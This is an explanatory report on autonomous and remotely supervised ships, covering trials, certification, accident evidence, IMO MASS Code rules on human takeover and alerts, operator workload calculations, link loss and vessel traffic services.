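Yara Birkeland is years behind its original schedule. According to gCaptain, when the fertiliser company Yara and the technology group Kongsberg announced the ship in 2017, they planned to sail it with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and fully autonomously from 2020. The ship has carried containers from Yara's factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, about seven nautical miles away, since April 2022.

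In *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland*, an article for Kongsberg, Aasen describes a ship that sails to its destination by itself and moors with robot arms. The ship's system uses machine learning to recognise objects on the water. By the time of the article, the crew had shrunk from five to three, and the law still required people on the bridge at all times. Aasen nevertheless places the ship at level four on an autonomy scale, "the current maximum". He does not report how often the crew intervene.

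Kongsberg was aiming for crewless sailing in 2025. In 2024, Yara expected the trial to be nearly complete by early 2026. The company explained that robust technical solutions had taken longer to develop than planned and that no regulations existed for such a ship.

Navigators have so far stayed aboard. Kongsberg Maritime describes the job that has moved ashore as the chief engineer's, which already consists largely of monitoring automated machinery. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that shore-based operation was approved for one vessel in July 2025 and for two per operator that October. In February 2026 the operating company, Massterly, began a trial in which one technician ashore supervised Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese at the same time. The ships had bridge teams aboard, and the technician said dialogue with them made the arrangement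 work.

The ships Marit and Therese carry goods for the grocery wholesaler ASKO between Horten and Moss, on opposite sides of the Oslofjord. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in July 2026 Marit still had two people aboard, who could take control if necessary.

DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* describes a more limited system for Bastø VI, a crewed car ferry on the same crossing. The system warns the ferry's navigators of obstacles missing from the chart and leaves the steering to them. DNV, a Norwegian classification society, reports tests in simulators and on the ferry but gives no figures for missed obstacles or false alarms.

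All three automated ships shuttle along short, familiar routes. Their designers can survey every shoal and berth in advance, and a technician can reach the ship within hours. Years of such crossings provide good evidence about the equipment's reliability, but much less about how it would perform in an unfamiliar strait.

### Reach Remote 1 and other uncrewed vessels

Reach Remote 1 inspects pipelines and surveys the seabed, partly with an underwater robot lowered on a cable. It began commercial work accompanied by a support vessel. In October 2025, Reach Subsea announced that Norway's maritime authority would let Reach Remote 1 work without one (*Reach Remote 1*, 2025). It received its full trading certificate in February 2026.

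The UK accepted the Norwegian certification in May, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) called Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous". However, *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026), from the vessel's owner, Reach Subsea, calls the certificate a milestone for "remotely operated vessels", and the 2025 permit was for operation "entirely through remote operations". The vessel has nobody aboard, but it depends on people ashore and leaves less of the navigation to software than Yara Birkeland, which has people aboard.

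The February contract covers surveying about 3,500 kilometres of pipeline, although a conventionally crewed ship will do some of the work where required. Reach Subsea (2026) later announced two more contracts and expected the three to fill most of the vessel's capacity from April to September. A sister vessel, Reach Remote 2, completed a 26-day remote operation off Australia, according to Kongsberg Maritime. It had travelled there from Norway as cargo on another ship.

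The published account of operating problems is short. Seagulls nested on Reach Remote 1's satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection. Losing the connection cuts a remotely operated vessel off from its navigator, but Kongsberg's article doesn't mention how long the interruptions lasted or what the vessel did during them.

Other operators also report long periods at sea. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) describes a five-day demonstration in June by the uncrewed vessel Pioneer, 16 to 20 nautical miles off Plymouth. Pioneer spent more than 100 hours at sea "without physical intervention", meaning that nobody had to go aboard. Operators in Plymouth monitored and controlled it throughout, so the figure is some evidence about the machinery and the radio link but not about the software's decisions. Distance records, such as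 the 12,500 nautical miles in the headline of Windtech International's *Uncrewed survey vessel completes 12,500 nautical miles across UK offshore wind farms*, have the same limitation, because the navigation software is tested far less when a remote pilot steers.

MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* gives two reasons why survey craft are ahead of cargo ships in autonomy. They mostly work within national waters, where a single government can approve them, and their job is largely to follow planned lines and return with comparable data. People still plan the missions, deal with exceptions and maintain the equipment. Krogness reports that Reach Remote 1 needs 75% fewer crew than the larger ship it replaces. Cargo ships can't shrink in the same way, and a researcher Krogness interviewed expects the saving there to come from one crew overseeing several vessels.

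### Japan's certified ships

The Nippon Foundation launched the MEGURI2040 project in 2020 because Japan's seafarers are ageing and declining in number. It aims for half of the country's domestic vessels to operate uncrewed by 2040. According to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026), early tests took place in crowded Tokyo Bay, over nearly 500 miles, and in one case for more than 18 hours.

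The project has since moved from trial voyages to ships in regular trade. The ferry Olympia Dream Seto runs between Japan's main island and the island of Shodoshima on a tight timetable, through heavy traffic. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* reports that three manufacturers each developed a collision-avoidance function for the ferry, then compared and refined the functions in tests. The system also handles berthing at narrow wharves, and staff at an office ashore can monitor the ferry and support its crew.

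Hokuren Maru No. 2 carries trucks of raw milk from Kushiro, on the northern island of Hokkaido, to Hitachi, north of Tokyo. Its route has many fishing boats, rough weather and fog, which make it a much more demanding test than a sheltered fjord. The working group reported an average "operational rate" of 96% in the sea area during the first onboard trials, in October 2023.

If the 96% figure is the share of time the system was in control, a 20-hour passage would include 48 minutes without it. Those minutes matter more than the rest of the passage. The figure would be the same whether the crew switched the system off in empty water to inspect a sensor or took over whenever fishing boats got close, but only the second would be a warning about safety. A count of interventions, with the reason for each, would be far more informative, but the article doesn't give one. The figure also predates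 the improvements the group made before the ship received its certificates.

The container ship Genbu, by contrast, was designed for autonomous operation. It has a class notation and a government certificate, according to the Japanese research company MTI, quoted by Orca AI (2026). Orca AI's cameras and machine-learned image recognition feed detections into a separate navigation system. Certification allows these ships to use autonomous navigation in commercial service, but it does not mean that they sail without a crew.

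The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* reported in June 2026 that the Letitia, a 135-metre inland container vessel, had navigated through the port of Rotterdam and docked itself while a skipper remained responsible and could intervene.

### From Prism Courage to an empty bridge

In the best-known ocean trial, in 2022, the gas carrier Prism Courage sailed from Texas through the Panama Canal to South Korea in 33 days with a crew aboard. Avikus, a subsidiary of the shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, announced that its software had steered the ship for about 10,000 of the 20,000 kilometres and had avoided other vessels around 100 times. Ships routinely alter course for each other, often when miles apart, so these manoeuvres did not necessarily prevent collisions. Judging the software would require knowing how close the ships came and how often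 the officers overrode it.

Four years later, Avikus wants to find out when the officers could leave the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the company's study with HD Hyundai's shipyard, the ship owner Polaris and the classification society ABS. The test case is a very large ore carrier that spends much of its time far from other traffic. Polaris will use the ship's operating data to decide when the bridge can be left unattended, taking into account how long the crew need to respond, and ABS will assess the concept's safety. The article doesn't report any voyages with an unattended bridge.

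Ships' engine rooms have worked this way for decades, running unattended at night with an alarm to call the engineer. An engine can often slow down or shut down before the engineer arrives, but a ship at sea keeps moving towards whatever set off the alarm.

Suppose the ore carrier is doing 14 knots and an officer needs ten minutes to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the situation. In that time the ship travels 2.3 nautical miles. If an oncoming ship is also doing 14 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 4.7 miles. Radar normally detects a large ship well beyond that range, so there is time to call the officer. But if the cameras first detect a drifting wooden boat at two miles, the carrier will reach it in under nine minutes, before the officer is ready to act. The software has to handle such encounters alone, even if light traffic makes them rarer.

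### A 52% fall in close encounters

On ships that people steer, Orca AI's cameras alert the watch officer to other vessels, and the officer decides what to do. MarineLink reports a 2026 study in which the company followed 139 ships, which together sailed over 10.8 million nautical miles. Between the "early adaptation period" and months 10 to 12, high-severity close encounters fell by 52%. MarineLink's article lists Orca AI and the ship insurer NorthStandard as sources and mentions no control group.

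The baseline is unusual because ships in the early adaptation period already have the system, so the comparison is between crews who are new to it and crews who have used it for most of a year. The 52% fall would understate the benefit if the alerts helped from the first day, and overstate it if the new screen distracted crews at first, since part of the fall would then be a return to normal.

There was also no comparison group of similar ships without the system, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Ships may have moved to quieter routes or sailed in a different season. Owners may have bought the system after a bad run of near misses, and a bad run is usually followed by a better one even if nothing changes. If the fleet went from 100 severe encounters to 48 over the same distance, while comparable ships without the system went from 100 to 70, the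 system would account only for the fall from 70 to 48, a reduction of 31% rather than 52%.

If Orca AI's own software detects and grades the encounters, an update that changes the threshold for "high severity" changes the result even if the ships behave exactly as before. Crews may also keep a wider distance because they know that managers ashore can see each close pass. This would make the ships safer, but a cheap recorder without image recognition might have the same effect.

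Close encounters are still a sensible measure because collisions are too rare. If a ship had one collision per century of service, 139 ships would have one or two in a year, too few to detect a halving. Orca AI could easily fix the study's main weakness by installing the cameras on a group of ships and, on a random half, recording encounters for several months without showing the crew any alerts. Until someone does this, the 52% figure justifies investigating the product further but is not an estimate of how much safer it makes a ship. It also provides no evidence about ships that steer themselves.

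### Human error and the NCL Salten

Early on 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran ashore near Trondheim, Norway, and stopped a few metres from a house. The officer on watch, who was alone on the bridge, told police he had fallen asleep. Sixteen people were aboard, and nobody was hurt.

A grounding caused by an officer falling asleep is a strong argument for automation, though the automation need not involve AI. A conventional autopilot with track control can follow a planned route around a bend, and a bridge watch alarm, which is little more than a timer, sounds if the officer shows no sign of activity for several minutes. Investigators of such a grounding therefore have to ask why these defences failed, and why one tired person was alone on the bridge. Such accidents also matter for plans for supervised autonomy, because an officer who only has to watch a screen can fall asleep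 too.

Advocates of autonomous ships often cite the share of accidents that involve human error, which the insurer Allianz and others have put at between 75% and 96%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as human error. The European Maritime Safety Agency linked about 58% of accident events between 2014 and 2023 to human action, but the human element played a part in about 80% of investigated cases when the agency included contributing factors such as poor planning or training.

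Neither percentage is the share of accidents that automation would prevent, because accident statistics include the cases in which people failed but leave out most of those in which people noticed a fault and corrected it. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 80 of them involving human error, and its crews prevent another 200. Software then replaces the crews and prevents 50 of the 80. If it also prevents 70% of the 200 that the crews used to prevent, the other 60 happen, and the yearly total rises from 100 to 110. If it prevents 90% of them, only 20 happen, and the total falls to 70. Whether automation reduces accidents therefore depends on the share of these cases that software would handle, which nobody records.

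Software removes some human errors but shifts others to different people. Programmers can choose the wrong thresholds, technicians can fit sensors incorrectly, and remote operators can misread screens. In 2017 Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala reviewed 100 accident reports to judge how each accident might have gone on an uncrewed ship. They expected fewer collisions and groundings, but worse consequences from accidents such as fires, because nobody would be aboard to respond.

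### Accidents on automated and uncrewed vessels

The clearest findings from an accident investigator concern much older automation, which used no machine learning. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that took its position from a satellite receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the antenna cable had come loose about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed, and the autopilot steered by that estimate for about 34 hours while wind and current pushed the ship sideways. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

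The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the company's failure to train them for it, and flaws in the system's design. The officers had chances to notice the error, but their regular position checks relied on the same receiver. One of them saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the entrance buoy for the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that one, but it marked a wreck miles to the west.

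Uncrewed boats have had accidents too, although the details come from journalists rather than an investigator's report. In August 2025 Reuters described a US Navy test off California in which one drone boat stalled and another, from a different manufacturer, struck it and rode over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the Navy's setbacks to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

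## How people supervise and take over autonomous ships

The person who takes over from an autonomous ship's software may be on the bridge, asleep in a cabin or in an office hundreds of miles away. IMO calls such an office a remote operations centre. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes operators there who monitor a ship that steers itself, give instructions to a whole fleet, or steer one ship directly. Switching from monitoring to steering is hard because an emergency allows only a few minutes to do it.

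### Inside a remote operations centre

A typical operator's desk has an electronic chart with the ship's planned route, the tracks and predicted passing distances of nearby vessels, camera pictures, and readings from the engine room. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* adds information that a conventional bridge does not need. Operators should know whether the link to the ship is working, which systems they can control, and which location is currently in control. They cannot feel what an officer on board would feel through the deck, such as a heavier roll or a change in the engine's vibration.

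The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes two operator roles. A backup operator keeps assessing the traffic and decides whether to step in, while a passive-control operator stands by until the system alerts them. Standing by takes less effort, so one person can cover more ships, but it works only for failures that the software detects. If the cameras miss a fishing boat, for example, the operator gets no alert.

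Under the Code's chapter on alerts, a ship should raise an alert when it enters a fallback state or fails to reach one, when it loses a backup system, or when a critical system is about to leave its operational design domain. Faults in the centre, such as a power failure, should also trigger alerts. Each situation should produce a single alert where practicable, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences. The sound should lead the operator to the desk that handles the function, and only the person in charge of that function should be able to silence it. The master should also receive alerts "at all times", which, taken literally, includes when the master is asleep.

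When control passes from one location to another, only one should be able to steer at a time, both the centre and the ship should show which one it is, and there should be no gap in control. One way to achieve this is for the ship to keep the record of which location has control. The new operator requests control, the ship confirms, and the old operator can then only watch. If the confirmation is lost, the new operator doesn't have control and has to ask again.

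The operators also have to pass on what they know. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on teams, argues that people build a shared understanding of a situation by talking, and that this understanding does not simply transfer from one person to the next. An incoming operator can see on the chart that the ship is ten degrees off its route, but may need a colleague to tell them that a fishing boat ahead has been behaving oddly.

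### Twenty minutes from alert to manoeuvre

In the crossing encounter described earlier, two ships at 12 knots will collide in 20 minutes if neither acts. Suppose the give-way ship's radar and AIS disagree about the other vessel's course, and the controller immediately alerts an operator ashore. The times in this table are assumptions, chosen to be realistic for an attentive operator and a fairly large ship.

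| Step | What happens | Minutes taken | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator ends a radio call and opens the alert | 1 | 19 |
| Understand | The operator compares radar, AIS and camera pictures, and checks for other traffic | 3 | 16 |
| Decide | The operator settles on a 60-degree turn to starboard | 1 | 15 |
| Act | The operator takes control and orders the turn | 1 | 14 |
| Ship responds | The hull swings through 60 degrees | 2 | 12 |

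An instant turn at the start would have given a passing distance of 2.8 nautical miles. Each minute of delay reduces that distance by about 0.14 miles (260 metres), so the ships now pass 1.7 miles apart. This assumes the ship holds its old course until the turn is complete, which slightly underestimates the distance. A 30-degree turn would have given 1.5 miles at the start but gives only 0.9 now, so an operator who takes over late needs a larger turn to pass at the same distance.

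If the company requires a mile of clearance, the operator has about five minutes to spare. That margin depends on an early alert. If the controller keeps trying to resolve the disagreement and alerts the operator only ten minutes before the ships would collide, an operator who responds just as quickly gets them past each other 0.3 miles apart. If the alert comes eight minutes before, the ship completes its turn just as the two meet.

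### How long captains need

Understanding the situation is the most uncertain step. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) studies this step on ordinary ships. To the captain, a ship already runs autonomously for most of the day, because an officer of the watch steers it and calls the captain only when something is wrong. The study therefore surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls.

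On average, the captains estimated that they need 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. In the most stressful call they could remember, they took an average of 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available.

The margin would be smaller for a slower-than-average captain in a situation that develops faster than average, so these averages are less reassuring than they look. Nine of the 47 said they would need five minutes in an emergency, and the longest answer was ten. If the operator in the crossing encounter took ten minutes to understand it instead of three, the ships would pass 0.7 miles apart. The figures also come from memory, and the team calls the sample too small to be representative.

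Operators ashore don't have to climb to the bridge, which should save time, but they may lose that time because nobody is there to brief them. Of 37 captains asked about their most stressful call to the bridge, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective and 11 found them ineffective. An officer can explain that the other ship isn't answering the radio and has just turned the wrong way, while an alarm usually indicates only that a value has crossed a limit.

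Car drivers take over much faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of road studies, reports an average of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures are a poor guide to ships because drivers are already in their seats with the road in front of them, and because researchers often stop timing when the driver first touches the wheel or brake, whether or not the driver has understood the hazard.

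### What the MASS Code expects of supervisors

Under clause 8.7 of the Code, crew and remote operators should be able to understand what the system reports, supervise it, check its decisions, and intervene or override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. Neither the clause nor COLREG, which also uses the phrase "ample time", specifies how many minutes that is. For the ship in the crossing encounter, ample time has to mean at least eight minutes plus a margin, which the company and the authority that approves the ship would have to agree on.

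Under the clause, people should also be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". No takeover literally meets that standard, because the person taking over always starts with less knowledge of the situation than someone who has been steering for an hour. A sensible reading is that the takeover should not make matters worse, but an approving authority could demand more.

Clause 16.5 calls for an override that is simple, gives control immediately and is independent of the system it overrides. If the navigation computer froze, a takeover button in its own menu would freeze too, but a separate switch that cuts the computer off from the rudder would still work. An override sent from shore also depends on the radio link, which the clause doesn't mention. Immediate control doesn't give the operator an understanding of the traffic, so someone who presses the button in the first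 minute of the crossing encounter has full control of a ship without knowing where the other one is heading.

Clause 14.2 is stricter about command. One human master is responsible for the ship at any given time, in every mode of operation. Several people may hold the post in turn during a voyage, so a shore centre could change masters with each shift. The master may be ashore only if nobody is aboard. A ship like Marit, with two people aboard, would therefore need one of them to be its master, no matter how much of the work had moved to shore.

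This rule runs into trouble at sea. The Code's chapter on rescue expects a crewless ship to be able to shelter survivors and let them talk to the remote operations centre. But once survivors are aboard, clause 14.2 calls for the master to be aboard as well, which is impossible. IMO presumably didn't intend this, but the clause contains no exception. It also limits the number of masters per ship and not the number of ships per master, so it doesn't stop one person from commanding several crewless ships at once. (Who is liable if that goes wrong is a separate legal question.)

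Under clause 16.4.1, the navigation system should be unable to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. The system may then follow the route within predefined limits without further approval, but it should alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan. Wider limits therefore let the software do more alone. In the crossing encounter, an immediate 60-degree turn takes the ship more than two miles off its route before the other vessel is clear. If the approved corridor extends one mile on each side of the route, the software must either leave it or make a smaller turn.

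### One operator, several ships

Man and Persson, who study remote operations centres for car and truck ferries, say that one change operators may face is having to watch several ships at once. How many ships an operator can handle depends on how often two of them need help at the same time.

Suppose each ship needs an operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. If p is that share and n is the number of ships, the chance that at least two need attention together is

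1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The second term is the chance that no ship needs attention, and the third is the chance that exactly one does.

| Ships per operator | Share of time with two or more needing attention | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 2.3% | 33 minutes |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2 hours |

When one operator watches ten ships instead of three, the workload roughly triples, but two or more ships need help at once twelve times as often. Operators can reduce waiting by sharing ships. If two operators jointly watch ten ships, a ship has to wait only when three or more need help at once. This happens 1.2% of the time, about half as often as when one operator watches five ships.

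When two ships need the same operator at once, handling one uses up the time available for the other. If the operator in the crossing encounter first spends ten minutes on another ship, the turn is complete only after 18 minutes, and the two crossing ships pass 0.3 miles apart.

Storms can cause trouble on many ships at once, but the calculation assumes that each ship needs help independently of the others. For example, ten ships might share a sea that is stormy 5% of the time. If each ship has a 50% chance of needing attention at any moment during a storm and a 2.6% chance otherwise, the average for each ship is still 5%. At least two ships would need help at the same time 7.5% of the time, slightly less than before, but five or more would need it together 3.1% of the time, or about 11 days a year. With independent ships, this would happen for about half an hour a year. A centre staffed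 for the average day would be overwhelmed during storms, when mistakes are most dangerous.

Managers can call in more staff when a storm is forecast, but a failure at a shared satellite provider comes without warning and can cut off every ship at once. When the link returns, ten alerts may arrive together. Ships that run the same software can also make the same mistake on the same day, for example after a faulty update.

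IMO has provided for some of this. Operators should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass one ship's alerts to another desk. An abnormal situation that affects several ships should count as an alarm, one of the higher levels of alert. Each ship needs its own document setting minimum staffing, and a centre with several ships also needs an overall watch plan. The Code suggests that adding even a second ship to a centre approved for one may be a reason to review the approval. No chapter sets a maximum number of ships per operator. A single limit would suit neither a ferry in a busy fjord nor an ore carrier in mid-ocean, but without one, each authority has to judge the company's own estimate of that 5%.

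### Experiments on attention

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested 32 navigators and video gamers in a simulator (*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, 2024). They watched one or three vessels for five or 30 minutes until something went wrong, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it. Some had software that advised them. Each person first faced an event that the automation detected and handed over, then one that the person had to detect.

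Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without the advice software. Longer monitoring affected boredom, but boredom had only minor effects on performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall, so some of the necessary skill may not come from years at sea. The boredom result is the least reassuring, because 30 minutes is an eighth of a normal watch and the participants knew they were in an experiment, while a real operator may go for weeks without an event.

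*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis, split 13 people into groups that monitored one, three or six vessels. Those with three or six felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload than those with one. The thesis can't show where the limit lies, because each group had only four or five people and they rated their own awareness. But both experiments found drawbacks to monitoring three vessels, well below the ten in the calculation.

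### Showing the software's reasons

An operator who can see why the software chose a manoeuvre may need less time to understand the situation. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 34 navigators and 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of detail, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

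More detail gave the navigators a better understanding of the situation and did not increase their mental workload. It also cancelled out the effect of heavy traffic on how well they understood the system's reasoning. But when the display included the reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it would do next. That delay matters in a takeover, and the team warns developers to be careful where time is short. According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes the experiment, the display's design drew on observations of and interviews with 11 navigators and on workshops with five. A display that engineers designed without such help might do worse.

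Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried giving one reason for a manoeuvre instead of all of them. Their planner uses model predictive control, without machine learning, and has separate penalties for collision risk, breaking COLREG, changing speed and other factors. To explain its choice, the software compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative and displays the penalty that is lower by the largest amount for the chosen one.

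In the earlier crossing encounter, with invented penalties, holding course scores 100 for collision risk, while a 60-degree turn to starboard scores 5 for collision risk and 12 for the change of course. The turn's biggest advantage is in collision risk, so the screen shows the two passing distances, 2.8 miles for the turn and zero for holding course. A 60-degree turn to port gives the same passing distance as the starboard turn but adds a penalty of 30 for breaking COLREG, so the screen shows the COLREG rule when comparing the two turns.

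Four experienced officers watched four simulated encounters and accepted or rejected the software's proposal in each. They liked the explanations, especially with several ships around, but one officer ignored them in a simple encounter because the plotted track was clear enough. The officers' answers also suggested that explanations add to the workload. In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four rejected the proposal because they wanted to radio the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break a COLREG rule. The software chose only among manoeuvres it could calculate, so its explanation didn't cover the option of a radio call.

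The test provides no evidence about speed, because its four participants watched videos that they could pause and rewind. A more serious limitation is that the simulated software knew the exact position of every ship. Supervisors are needed most when the software has wrong information about other ships, and its explanation is then wrong too. If the planner has misjudged the other ship's course, the screen will still show a passing distance of 2.8 miles. The method also selects only from costs on which the chosen manoeuvre scores better, so operators never see reasons to prefer the alternative. And it needs a list of costs to compare, which a trained steering network doesn't have.

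### Can people supervise a system that rarely fails?

The officers of the Royal Majesty failed to notice for 34 hours that their position was wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, while removing the daily practice that would have prepared them. More reliable automation makes this worse, because supervisors have less reason to expect a failure.

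If a ship raises 20 alerts a day and one a month matters, the operator dismisses about 600 harmless alerts for each important one. An operator supervising three such ships handles 60 alerts a day. Dismissing an alert quickly is nearly always right, so it becomes a habit.

Seafarers share the concern about practice. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports on an NTNU study in which captains and mates on Norwegian ships had little trust in the safety of autonomous ships. They feared losing their own skills and becoming too dependent on the technology, though they did not object to it as such. These opinions don't measure any loss of skill, but they come from the people companies would recruit as remote operators. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) describes the same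 tension from the designer's side, where automation is supposed to relieve people of work but they must still understand it well enough to overrule it.

Incentives can slow operators further. Aarset (2026) reports in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* that two NTNU researchers, Aalberg and Alsos, have asked what would happen if operators were penalized for taking control. Norway's road authority plans to use automated ferries, monitored from shore, between Lavik and Oppedal from autumn 2026. The researchers have not measured an effect, but captains may wait longer to intervene if their company treats the number of interventions, which regulators need to know, as a sign of failure.

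Designers can respond in several ways, most obviously by improving the alerts. The captains' low opinion of bridge alarms suggests that they could be much better. Fewer alerts would make each one more credible, but raising the threshold for an alert also delays it. In the crossing encounter, a ten-minute delay reduced the passing distance from 1.7 miles to 0.3. Explanations help people who are already paying attention, but they take some time to read.

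Another approach is to have the software do something safe while the operator assesses the situation. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes a model that interprets camera images and text, then suggests one cautious manoeuvre, or none, with a short reason. The operator would be able to override it immediately. This could give the operator several minutes, if the cautious manoeuvre is in fact safe.

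Narrowing the operational envelope is the strongest response, because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. If the cameras detect a drifting boat two miles away, the ship reaches it in ten minutes at 12 knots and in 20 at six. Limiting the ship to six knots in fishing grounds at night therefore gives the operator as much time as in the crossing encounter. However, voyages take longer. The company also has to set the limits so that the ship doesn't repeatedly leave the envelope, since each exit may mean another handover, and the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* finds that unsafe human actions concentrate in handovers and emergencies.

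None of these measures makes a person a reliable safeguard against a fast, rare failure that raises no alert. If a danger can develop faster than a person can take over, the company has to show that the software can handle it without help.

### When the link fails

A crewless ship has no human supervisor if its communication link is lost. IMO calls for a connection that keeps its full capacity after any single failure, which could mean two satellite services with separate antennas. If capacity drops, important data should take priority, so that a rudder command gets through before a camera picture. The ship should monitor the link's quality and enter a fallback state "when necessary".

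Those two words leave a choice between carrying on and entering a fallback state. A ship that was already steering itself across an empty ocean could reasonably carry on for a while. But under clause 8.7 people should always be able to take over, and during the outage nobody can, even if the ship enters a fallback state and stops. Until the link returns, the ship's safety depends on its software and machinery.

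Designers can set a ship's response to a lost communication link in stages. For example, a ship travelling at 12 knots might ignore a break of 30 seconds, in which it covers 185 metres. It might slow down after two minutes, then stop after ten and hold position, or anchor if the water is shallow enough. Under the Code, the anchor should work by remote or autonomous control during a fallback state, but only autonomous control works without a link.

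Losing the link in the middle of a takeover is harder to handle. Suppose the link goes down just after the operator orders the 60-degree turn. If the ship follows that last order indefinitely, it will eventually run into something else. If it returns to its own plan, it relies on the same software that needed the operator's help. A reasonable rule would be to complete the turn, hold the new course until the other vessel is well clear, and then slow down, but somebody has to write and test it before the voyage.

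Other vessels don't have to keep clear of an autonomous ship just because it has stopped. Under COLREG, a ship drifting with working engines still has duties towards others, and the Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. A ship that has lost contact with its master also can't get approval for a new voyage plan, so it can divert around a storm only if the master approved an alternative route beforehand.

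When seagulls disrupted the connection to Reach Remote 1, only that vessel was affected. If a centre that runs ten ships loses its connection, all ten may enter fallback states at the same time, and a backup centre has to take them over one by one. The backup centre's staff need time to understand each ship, as any new master does.

### When the control centre is compromised

An intruder in the control centre is more dangerous than a lost connection, because the ship keeps receiving commands that look valid. The Code expects ships and centres to check that data come from an authorised source, but these checks don't help if the intruder is using an authorised workstation.

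Under clause 12.4.3, the company should have a way to detect a breach early and a separate mechanism for cutting off the centre's communications and control. The mechanism has to be separate because an intruder could otherwise disable it. The ship should then enter a fallback state until it has a secure connection to a secure centre, or until someone takes control from another location, possibly on board. The security plan should state where control will go, and the ship should reconnect to the original centre only after someone has confirmed that the centre is secure. An attacker who can trigger the mechanism can stop a whole fleet without having to steer any of the ships, so the mechanism is itself a target.

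A ship could also protect itself by refusing any order that would cause a collision or run it aground. This would stop an intruder, but it would also stop a master who wants to beach a sinking ship to save it. The ship could instead wait for a second centre to confirm such an order, but clause 16.5 calls for an override that works immediately.

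## AI in vessel and air traffic control

A traffic controller is responsible for dozens of vessels or aircraft but cannot move any of them directly. The controller speaks to a crew, who must hear the message, accept it and carry it out. The vehicle then takes time to respond.

The vehicles also affect one another. Ten vessels form 45 pairs that could collide, and twenty form 190. An instruction to one vessel changes its position relative to all the others, so it can solve one conflict and create another. Suppose a controller asks a tanker to slow from 12 knots to eight so that a ferry can cross ahead of it. A container ship one nautical mile behind the tanker, still doing 12 knots, will reach it in 15 minutes. The controller has to slow the container ship too, and then check for vessels behind it.

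### What a vessel traffic service may order

Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, governments set up a vessel traffic service where they think the volume of traffic or the degree of risk justifies one. They can make its use compulsory only within their territorial seas, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast.

A draft guideline from IALA, the international body for vessel traffic service (VTS) standards, divides VTS work into three tasks: giving ships information, managing their movements, and responding when a situation becomes unsafe. The ship's master still decides how to carry out an instruction, so advice from software in a VTS centre has to pass through both the operator and the master before it affects the ship. Either of them can reject bad advice, but the two steps also delay the effect of good advice.

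### Tools in the traffic centre

Most of the tools start by predicting where each vessel will be in the next few minutes. The simplest method extends the present course in a straight line, but in a winding channel this wrongly predicts that nearly every ship will run aground. A model trained on years of AIS tracks can instead predict a turn at the buoy where similar ships have turned before. This is more accurate for a typical ship, but less accurate for one in trouble. If the officer has fallen asleep, as on the NCL Salten, the ship may carry straight on while the model predicts the usual turn. A centre can guard against this by raising an alert whenever a ship passes its expected turning point without turning.

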